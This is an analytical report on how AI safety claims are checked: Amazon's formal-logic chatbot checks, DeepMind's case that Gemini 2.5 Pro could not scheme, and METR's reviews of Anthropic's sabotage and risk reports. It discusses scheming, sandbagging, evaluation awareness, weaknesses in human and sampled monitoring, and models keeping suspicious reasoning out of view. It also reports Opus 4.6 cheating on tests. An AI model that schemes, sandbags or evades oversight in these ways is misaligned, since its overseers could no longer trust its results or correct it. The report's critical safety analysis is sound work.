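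Ammann expects that as proving scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs, which people must audit carefully. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes AI agents that derive a specification from what the developer meant, translate the program into a language that proof software can read, and search for a proof. The paper warns against calling the whole process formal verification of the original program, because nobody has formally established that the translations and the description of the environment are correct. It prefers the term "formal program reasoning".

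The main public programme built on the framework has changed direction. Safeguarded AI, funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began in 2024 to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had cancelled a planned machine-learning strand because AI companies' models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities he had meant to fund to arrive anyway. The programme moved the strand's £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and has made cybersecurity the first application. Her examples of later applications include medical devices, power grids and clinical trials, but not general-purpose chatbots.

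Proofs about neural networks themselves remain narrow. A verifier may be able to prove that no sufficiently small change to one picture will alter an image classifier's answer. The proof does not show that the answer is right, or what the network will do with other pictures. Such proofs cover networks far smaller than the largest language models.

For a neural network that controls a machine, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases until the system settles in a safe state, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy until it stops. They can train a second network to propose the function and then check it with conventional software, which is much easier than finding it. Ammann considers this promising where a direct proof may be infeasible, as with a network that stabilizes a power grid. The result would still depend on the model of the grid.

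### Amazon's "up to 99% accuracy"

Amazon sells a tool that uses formal logic to check chatbot answers. A company whose chatbot advises employees about leave, for example, can use it to check each answer against its leave policy. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, announced the tool in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), which promised "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate and described the tool as "not guessing or predicting accuracy". At the full launch, however, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed up to 99 per cent accuracy at detecting correct responses. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure and promised "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing".

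AWS's user guide, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, explains how the tool works. The customer uploads a document containing the rules, and a language model turns it into logical formulas and a list of variables. The customer reviews and tests the result. When the chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into the same variables, and the tool checks whether the translated answer follows from the formulas or contradicts them.

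Only this last step is a proof. It shows how the translated answer relates to the translated rules, but a language model may have made a mistake in either translation. The tool gives customers scores for how accurately and completely the formulas represent their document. AWS acknowledges in the guide that the accuracy of the checks depends on the quality of the translation.

The tool does not check anything that the variables do not capture. In AWS's example, it might accept the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. The tool also reports problems without blocking anything, so the customer's software has to determine what to do with a bad answer.

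AWS does not explain in its 2026 announcement what the 99 per cent measures, which answers it tested or how many of them were wrong. The figure does not appear in the guide. "Accuracy in detecting correct responses" could mean at least three things. The table shows what each would imply for a chatbot that gives 100,000 answers a month, assuming for illustration that 5,000 of them are wrong.

| What "99 per cent" might mean | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that the tool rejects |
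|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent of all verdicts are right | 0 to 1,000 | The rest of the 1,000 errors |
| The tool accepts 99 per cent of correct answers | 0 to 5,000 | 950 |
| 99 per cent of the answers that pass are correct | 950, if 95,000 answers pass | 950 |

On the first reading, the tool misjudges 1 per cent of answers, which makes 1,000 wrong verdicts a month and 12,000 a year. If every wrong verdict passed a wrong answer, a fifth of the chatbot's mistakes would reach users. The second reading puts no limit on how many mistakes get through. Because the claim is "up to" 99 per cent, the error rate may also be higher in ordinary use.

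A company that wants to rely on the tool needs to know how many wrong answers pass when its own customers ask about its own rules. It can find out only by testing the tool on a sample of real questions whose correct answers it already knows.

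## Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model is safe, so developers who argue for a model's safety rely mainly on tests of its behaviour. One of the clearest published examples is Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Mary Phuong and colleagues published it in May 2025 in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers.

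A year later, outside reviewers Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praise it as unusually explicit about its reasoning, but conclude that it has important gaps if used to justify deploying a model.

### The argument and its logic

The case is an inability argument and depends on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant facts about the setting in which the model runs. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

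1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If H stands for the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, S for stealth and A for awareness, premise 1 is H → (S and A). Premise 2 is "not S or not A", which is the same as "not (S and A)", so "not H" follows. The argument is valid, and DeepMind doesn't have to show that the model has no bad goals, which would be harder. The case also has some redundancy, because DeepMind offered evidence that the model lacked each ability but needed it to lack only one. A critic must therefore either undermine premise 1 or show that the evidence fails for both abilities.

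Barrett and colleagues dislike this either-or structure and recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are absent. They argue that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still do harm if somebody put the missing information in its prompt. This is an objection to premise 1, since the structure is sound if harm requires both abilities.

The wording of the top-level claim is a bigger problem, because the claim covers more than scheming, while almost all the evidence is about scheming. In DeepMind's diagram, the claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is firmer than "almost certainly incapable" and doesn't mention scheming, so it also covers accidents and other failures that involve no deception. After Phuong clarified the claim, the reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose, because it assumed that oversight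 would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming.

### The 16 tests

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) summarises the evidence for premise 2. In five stealth tests, the model received a devious objective and had to achieve it without raising suspicion. In one, it handled customer-support tickets and could resolve more of them by cheating if an overseer did not notice. The testers compared its scores with those of people who did the same tasks. Another 11 tests covered situational awareness, and most checked whether the model could work out that a setting in its environment was blocking its task and then change that setting.

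Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the 11 awareness tests. On eight of the awareness tests it did not succeed once in 50 trials, and its highest success rate on the other three was 46 per cent. On two of the stealth tests, Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, it succeeded about 45 and 35 per cent of the time, which Google describes as similar to human performance.

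The human scores are a weak basis for comparison because few people took the tests and their results varied a lot. DeepMind, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, warned readers to take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Fifty failures also do not rule out a success rate of 6 per cent, because a model with that rate would fail 50 independent attempts in a row about once in 20 cases. Whether 6 per cent matters depends on how the model is used. If a model were caught scheming in 94 of every 100 attempts, its developer would probably stop it early. But 6 per cent is a lot if a company runs the model many thousands of times a day and overlooks some of the failures.

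### How the reviewers worked

The six members of the review team each worked about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise had little contact with the team.

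The team used Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby built around the search for defeaters. Each member first read the case alone and noted any doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. Two members then each took a branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step and criticised each other's work. The team also modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, checked the literature DeepMind cited and weighed the test results. To counter confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

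Their published list has 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already raised ten of them itself.

Robin Bloomfield co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent trial of his method, and the team did not compare the method with any other. Barrett and colleagues report that many of their findings were already evident at the first reading, a week after they had studied the method, and that the members with the most relevant experience spotted them most readily. Much of the remaining effort went into supplying things DeepMind had not published, such as a description of the system. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A regulator with the power to demand documents might therefore need less time than they did to reach the same point.

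### Whether severe harm requires both abilities

Premise 1 is hard to assess because DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it said that a self-driving car crash would not count, that the permanent destruction of humanity would, and that society should decide about everything in between. The reviewers replied that while society has not decided, the developer must still say how much harm its own case covers. They adopted their own definition of severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

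DeepMind reasoned that a model would need top human-level stealth because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company, and the model would be under similar oversight. In the diagram, DeepMind labels the support for this step "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found a short paragraph of argument with no worked examples or case studies.

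They offered counter-examples instead. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a person or team with access to an important system made one bad change that required no stealth, and the usual controls did not stop it.

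CrowdStrike is a clear counter-example to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold. Both were accidents, whereas premise 1 in its narrower form concerns deliberate deception. The trading losses at Société Générale, also mentioned by the reviewers, come closer because a trader was hiding what he did. Still, the accidents show that a single approved change can cause enormous damage. A scheming model might need to get only one change past a reviewer, and could pass it off as a mistake if someone noticed. "Top human-level" therefore looks like too high a bar, though these cases don't establish where the bar should be.

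How much stealth the model needs also depends on how closely people watch it. If they check an AI's work less carefully than an employee's, perhaps because there is far more of it, the model needs less. DeepMind listed this problem among the defeaters for its own safety case. The case is therefore partly an argument about control, and it would need evidence that the oversight works, which DeepMind did not provide.

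For situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two earlier works. The reviewers accept that these works support a link between awareness and deliberate scheming, but found nothing in them showing that "basic" awareness is the minimum needed for severe harm. One of the works also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as a model exploiting loopholes in how its developers reward it.

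Barrett and colleagues also could not tell exactly which system the case covered. DeepMind had limited it to "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It did not specify whether "the model" included long-term memory, tools, access rights and safeguards. The reviewers described such a system as having 11 components, only one of which is the language model. The other components can supply what the language model lacks. For instance, a prompt may describe the company's network, or an employee may give the model far more access than it needs. The reviewers worked through three scenarios of this kind, in which stealth and situational awareness would help to cause harm but were not necessary. Those scenarios begin with human error, so they count more against the broad claim in the diagram than against the narrow claim about scheming.

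### Whether the model lacks the abilities

To assess premise 2, Barrett and colleagues weighed the test results by comparing likelihoods, as in the lift brake example. They gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | How strongly the evidence supports it |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderately |
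| The model does worse than humans on these tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weakly |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weakly |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderately |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weakly |

The claims about performance on the tests fare better than the claims about the abilities themselves, and the safety case needs the latter.

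The ratings are low partly because many of the tests are alike. Nine of the 11 awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a tool and finding information in logs, so there are about three different awareness tests. The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. They thought Decision Sabotage measured persuasion more than stealth, and that a model could fail the test of long-term strategy because it was bad at planning.

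They also complain that DeepMind tested mainly the base model in isolation. This is somewhat overstated, because they themselves report that the model ran as an agent on a Linux computer and could read its own code and settings. But most tests lasted a single session and so could not detect awareness that builds up over weeks through stored notes and repeated use.

### Why failing a test is weak evidence of inability

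Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model may also fail at a task it can do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. This makes tests of scheming circular, because a model can sandbag for strategic reasons only if it realises that it is being tested and what the result will be used for. Those are forms of situational awareness, so a low score could come from a model with very little awareness or from one with enough to hide it. DeepMind acknowledged the problem, but the reviewers found no attempt in the safety case to rule it out. Google describes only modest checks for these tests. Staff spot-checked samples for correctly formatted prompts and computer outputs, and used AI to look for obvious cheating.

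Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results even if the model does not plan to deceive anyone. A 2026 post, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, describes tests of three later Gemini models, some of which received a hidden goal in their instructions. A reader commented on the post that awareness of the test sometimes made the models behave more safely, but sometimes made them behave less safely because a model might conclude that it was supposed to demonstrate its skill at deception. The reader also wrote that sabotage became less common when the testers removed phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt. These tests measured what models tend to do, whereas DeepMind's safety case concerns what they can do. Still, if a few words can change a model's behaviour this much, a score from one prompt does not reliably predict results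 in other settings.

Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model has, a problem known as poor elicitation. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) states that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation when it tested for sabotage ability. The scoring method also affects the results. In its May 2025 card, Google recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on a benchmark of machine-learning research and reported an average of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human solution. The same card also puts the model at roughly 10 to 30 per cent of expert performance, apparently in text left over from the earlier calculation.

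The last reason is that conditions in actual use may differ from the test, for example because the model has better tools, more time or a longer memory.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the combined effect of these doubts. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability before any tests, and a model without the ability fails the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a model with the ability fails only 5 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Failing the tests then lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

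Now suppose a capable model has a 15 per cent chance of sandbagging. If it doesn't sandbag, there is a 20 per cent chance that the testers' methods are too weak to elicit the ability. If their methods are good enough, there is still a 30 per cent chance that the ability appears only with tools or memory that the tests leave out. The chance that the ability shows up is therefore 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48 per cent, so a capable model fails the tests about 52 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.95 / 0.52, or about 1.8, and failing the tests reduces the chance of the dangerous ability only from 20 to 12 per cent. Ruling out sandbagging would raise the ratio to just 2.2, because the other two problems would remain.

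Adding similar tests does not help much. If the tests were independent and each had a ratio of 2, three would have a combined ratio of 8, and 11 would have a combined ratio of 2¹¹, or 2,048. These figures are too high if one cause, such as sandbagging, can make the model fail all the tests at once.

### The three counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument that a developer has not justified its conclusion. It does not have to show that harm will occur. The reviewers wrote three, each challenging an essential part of DeepMind's case.

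The first concerns the tests and has six parts, any one of which could undermine the case if it were strong enough. Most develop the doubts about sandbagging, narrow coverage and differing conditions. The most far-reaching is that no set of behavioural tests could be sufficient. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and Barrett and colleagues know of no way to do this by testing a system without looking inside it. On this view, DeepMind could not have repaired its case with better tests of the same kind unless it also had other evidence, for example from research into the model's internal workings.

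The second counter-case is about human oversight. An AI can work faster than an employee and produce more than people can review. Its copies share the same weaknesses, so many of them may fail in the same way at once, which rarely happens with human staff. Reviewers get tired, come under time pressure and learn to trust a system that is usually right. DeepMind's own Decision Sabotage test supports this concern, as models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. If AI also helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight depends partly on the AI it is supposed to check.

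Third, DeepMind relied entirely on evidence about the model and offered none about how the organisation controls updates, protects its testing software or resists commercial pressure.

### Research exercise or release decision

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be the wrong standard, because they could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision or had meant it as research. DeepMind published its tests so that others could run them, and identified half of the defeaters on the reviewers' list before they did, which suggests that it was not only trying to reassure the public. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

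Google DeepMind's safety policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, gives some support to the research reading. The September 2025 version describes the capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and sets no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels.

In its May 2025 model card, Google nevertheless cited the paper by Phuong and colleagues, stated that the model had not reached either level for deceptive behaviour, and concluded from this and its other tests that the model was "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Readers of the card would reasonably take that as a justification for releasing the model. Google had already released it in late March without a safety report, as Fortune (2025) noted at the time.

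DeepMind was honest in listing the defeaters, but listing them does not resolve them. It argued that its case would hold in the near future despite these doubts, without estimating the risks they left or explaining why those risks were acceptable. Such omissions are normal in a research paper, but an authority asked to approve a deployment would have to send the case back.

### How long the case stays valid

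According to the reviewers, DeepMind intended the case to cover the model's "immediate successors" for about four months. For this, the case relied on a safety margin, with Google setting alert thresholds well below the capability levels it worries about. Google assumes that if a model stays below them, models developed before the next round of tests will not reach the dangerous levels.

Google applied this assumption almost at once. When it updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it relied on the March version's stealth and awareness results instead of repeating those tests. It did repeat some cybersecurity tests, because the March version had reached an alert threshold in that area. The new version solved 22 of 48 challenges and the old one solved 21, so the assumption looks reasonable for that ability and for a small update.

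Larger updates are riskier. In February 2026 Google released a new version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that it scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1. The article draws on work by the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' promises. When the group asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further safety tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, though Google had not confirmed this.

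If she is right, the difference may have mattered for scheming. The reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* refers to a finding that Gemini 3.1 showed more scheming-related reasoning than versions 3.0 and 2.5. It leaves open whether 3.1 had worse goals or was just better at spotting opportunities.

More fundamentally, Barrett and colleagues argue that a useful AI agent has to understand its surroundings, plan ahead and anticipate what people think, and that these abilities also help it to scheme. As the developer improves them, it undermines its own safety case, which depends on the model being unable to scheme. A fixed period of four months does not account for how fast these abilities improve. The reviewers want the developer to name measurable events that would end the case's validity, such as a jump in test scores, a new set of tools or a wider group of users.

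Google DeepMind had planned for the point at which it could no longer argue that a model was unable to scheme. Its framework at the time of Gemini 2.5 Pro's release set one level at which a model becomes capable of undermining control, and a second at which automated monitoring is no longer a sufficient safeguard. For Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, Google DeepMind says it monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops it when necessary. A safety case based on monitoring could remain valid for a model that is able to scheme, but the developer would have to show how often the monitor catches a model that is trying to evade it.

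## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mostly from published documents. METR, the evaluation non-profit, has had much better access to Anthropic. Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic published four main reports on the catastrophic risk from its models. METR reviewed two in full and one section of a third, using confidential material and answers from Anthropic's staff.

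| Report | Anthropic's conclusion | Main support | Outside verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Risk very low but not fully negligible | The models do long tasks badly and cannot reliably hide what they do | METR agreed |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Tests found no dangerous goals, and the model's abilities are limited | METR agreed but found several supporting claims weak |
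| Risk Report, February 2026, section on automated research | Very low | A survey of 16 employees | METR agreed but found the evidence inadequate |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Misalignment risk low | The models probably cannot act covertly, and safeguards would limit the harm | Anthropic's oversight trust had not requested a review |

### The pilot report of October 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot report as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose on the company. They assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, where sabotage means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. For example, a model that writes a company's code might plant a back door or distort the results of safety research.

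The report claims that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes, cannot reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist between conversations. Anthropic applied these general claims to nine ways sabotage could happen and concluded that each added little risk.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with the report's conclusion but disputes how much the second claim covers. Opus 4 might have to write out its reasoning to sabotage an experiment, but it might be able to recognise a test, or lean towards a bad goal, without writing out any reasoning. Staff monitoring its written reasoning would see no warning. METR thought this unlikely to cause serious harm, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

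Anthropic and METR also disagreed about sandbagging. Anthropic argued that a model had little to gain from appearing weak, since people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do damage. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better opportunity.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of 11 February 2026 reached nearly the same conclusion about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, but relied more on evidence about the model's goals. Anthropic had tested the model in simulated scenarios, examined its internal workings and monitored its early use, and found no sign of dangerous, consistent goals. Anthropic also argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from these checks.

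In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk was very low but not negligible, but is "uncertain" whether the model could hide its goals. Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how this awareness affected its behaviour. Other testers had also seen misconduct that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring the model's abilities, METR found 19 runs in which it cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, although the two counts used different methods. Cheating on a test is far less serious than planning a catastrophe, but an assessment that missed minor misconduct may also have missed something worse.

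Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment measured whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and the model had probably done worse than Anthropic reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

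METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10 per cent to nearly all of its use. If the monitored sessions are a random tenth and a model misbehaves in ten sessions, there is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of those ten is monitored, however accurate the monitor is.

METR was more confident in its verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is fairly weak evidence about sabotage, because successful sabotage might stay hidden for much longer.

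### The February 2026 argument about automated research

Later in February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) extended the analysis to four kinds of catastrophic risk. It was the first under the third version of the company's safety policy, and Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development, but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

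Anthropic worries that AI could speed up research so much that a country or company gains overwhelming power, or that people lose control of the technology. It rated the present risk as very low. The argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and better tools would not change that within three months.
2. It therefore cannot fully automate research on AI.
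3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model cannot fully automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic's tests no longer gave much support to the first step. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the abilities of an entry-level researcher, but the model scored 0.613. However, it solved only about 21 of 45 hard programming problems in a public benchmark. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and believed the pace had been steady, but had little confidence in that estimate.

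The claim therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical employees about whether Opus 4.6, with improved tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

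METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at that "none". Five employees had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Three said a replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a no.

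### How little the survey answers limit the risk

The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49 per cent would have had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero. The table assumes that "likely" meant at least 50 per cent and "already possible" meant 100 per cent.

| Answer | First replies | After follow-up | Chance implied |
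|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 15 | 0 to 50% |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 50 to 100% |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 | Unknown |

The lowest possible average of the first replies is (11 × 0 + 3 × 50 + 2 × 100) / 16, or about 22 per cent. The highest is (11 × 50 + 3 × 100 + 2 × 100) / 16, or about 66 per cent. After the follow-up, the average of the 15 direct answers could be anywhere from zero to just under 50 per cent.

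METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 per cent, which would be closer to "very low". The survey implied a limit 50 times higher. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

Asking more people would not have solved this problem. If the 15 direct answers came from a random sample of staff, a result with no yes answers would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with 18 per cent of all staff saying yes. A larger sample would reduce that share, but everyone who would answer no could still believe that the chance was 49 per cent. METR accordingly treated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answers as a significant one.

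The way Anthropic ran the survey may also have lowered the estimates. Anthropic began the survey by telling employees that their answers would help decide whether the model needed a stricter safety level. A heading above the key question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could correct answers that overstated the risk but not ones that understated it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

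Even a precise survey would have measured only employees' beliefs. METR doubts that people accurately judge how AI affects productivity, based on its own experiments with programmers. It is especially sceptical of their guesses about what a model they have hardly used could do with better tools.

### Gaps in the later steps

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain whether that was enough to make the risk low. Research might still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction. Anthropic had shown that full automation was out of reach, but that did not rule out such a speed-up.

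The same survey contained weak evidence of such an effect. Employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, or a doubling of output. Those figures may be badly wrong, for the reason METR gives, and one person's output is not the same as the pace of research. But if Anthropic trusted its staff to judge what the model could not do, it also needed to explain why their productivity estimates did not matter.

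METR thought the third step was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic had not compared AI research with biology or cybersecurity to show that AI research would be automated first.

### A correct conclusion with inadequate support

METR ultimately agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic privately shared more information, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was still not enough.

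Two other kinds of evidence filled the gap. METR had measured how well Opus 4.6 did on long software tasks. The public had also been using the model for months, and no credible report had emerged that it was substantially automating research in any dangerous field. The lack of such reports is better evidence about research ability than about sabotage, because many users would have liked to automate their research, and some would probably have announced it if they had succeeded.

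A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. For example, a lift's brake may be sound even if the owner tested it only with an empty car. Months of carrying full loads would be a good reason to trust the brake, but would not make the original test any better.

An authority that had to decide before release would have had the saturated tests, the survey and whatever else it could obtain from the company, but not those months of public use. On METR's account, that evidence would probably not have justified the rating "very low", even though the rating turned out to be reasonable. If the authority approved the model anyway, it would be relying on the company's luck or judgement, and a similar rating might be wrong for the next model.

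METR began this review on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. On 7 April, before METR had finished, Anthropic published a separate risk assessment of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, to which METR's verdict did not apply.

### What the reviews changed

METR did not dispute the overall rating in any of the three reports, but its questions led to changes in the arguments. An early draft of its pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so METR must have dropped more than 11 of the original 23 as Anthropic revised the report or supplied more information.

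The most important correction concerned Opus 4's written reasoning, which Anthropic monitors for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards a model for keeping suspicious remarks out of its reasoning, the model may learn to omit them without changing its behaviour. Anthropic first told METR that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of the report.

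The February sabotage report also improved. Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would arise mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful actions. METR objected that they could also arise in other stages of training. Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. In its review of that version, METR removed two significant and six minor issues and accepted the claim about training without its earlier reservation. It still objected to using the staff survey to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

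METR expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report's account of the survey by making clear that one person had never directly answered the question and specifying that employees had considered only "modest" improvements to the model's tools. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original text and the version it expected, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Reviewing the original text keeps a record of mistakes that would otherwise disappear when the developer updates its report.

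Small wording errors can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Three days after releasing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red team had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

### The terms of METR's reviews

For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a critical review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier safety tests, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR judged the redactions in the public version justified, which readers could not have checked themselves. In its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points.

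METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist for the pilot, listing statements that had to be true for METR's assessment to hold. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each statement and explain its answer. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. Another was that Anthropic had not seen the model deliberately fail tests during training. METR published the statements but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

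To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, and that person's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

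METR therefore had to take much on trust. The mistaken answer about training pressure was discovered because METR asked a further question and Anthropic investigated it honestly. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewer could have repeated the first answer, and one interview probably would not have exposed it.

A mutual confidentiality agreement also allowed Anthropic to examine each review before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review. In the March 2026 review, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Nothing was redacted from the May 2026 review of the section on automated research, though Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

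Anthropic did not use its veto against either 2026 review, though both were critical. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can suppress a report has some reason to soften it. METR wants to limit future checks to the removal of sensitive information. Its separate *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies, and METR did not give them a right of approval.

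### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report also covered Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic was using internally and did not plan to release.

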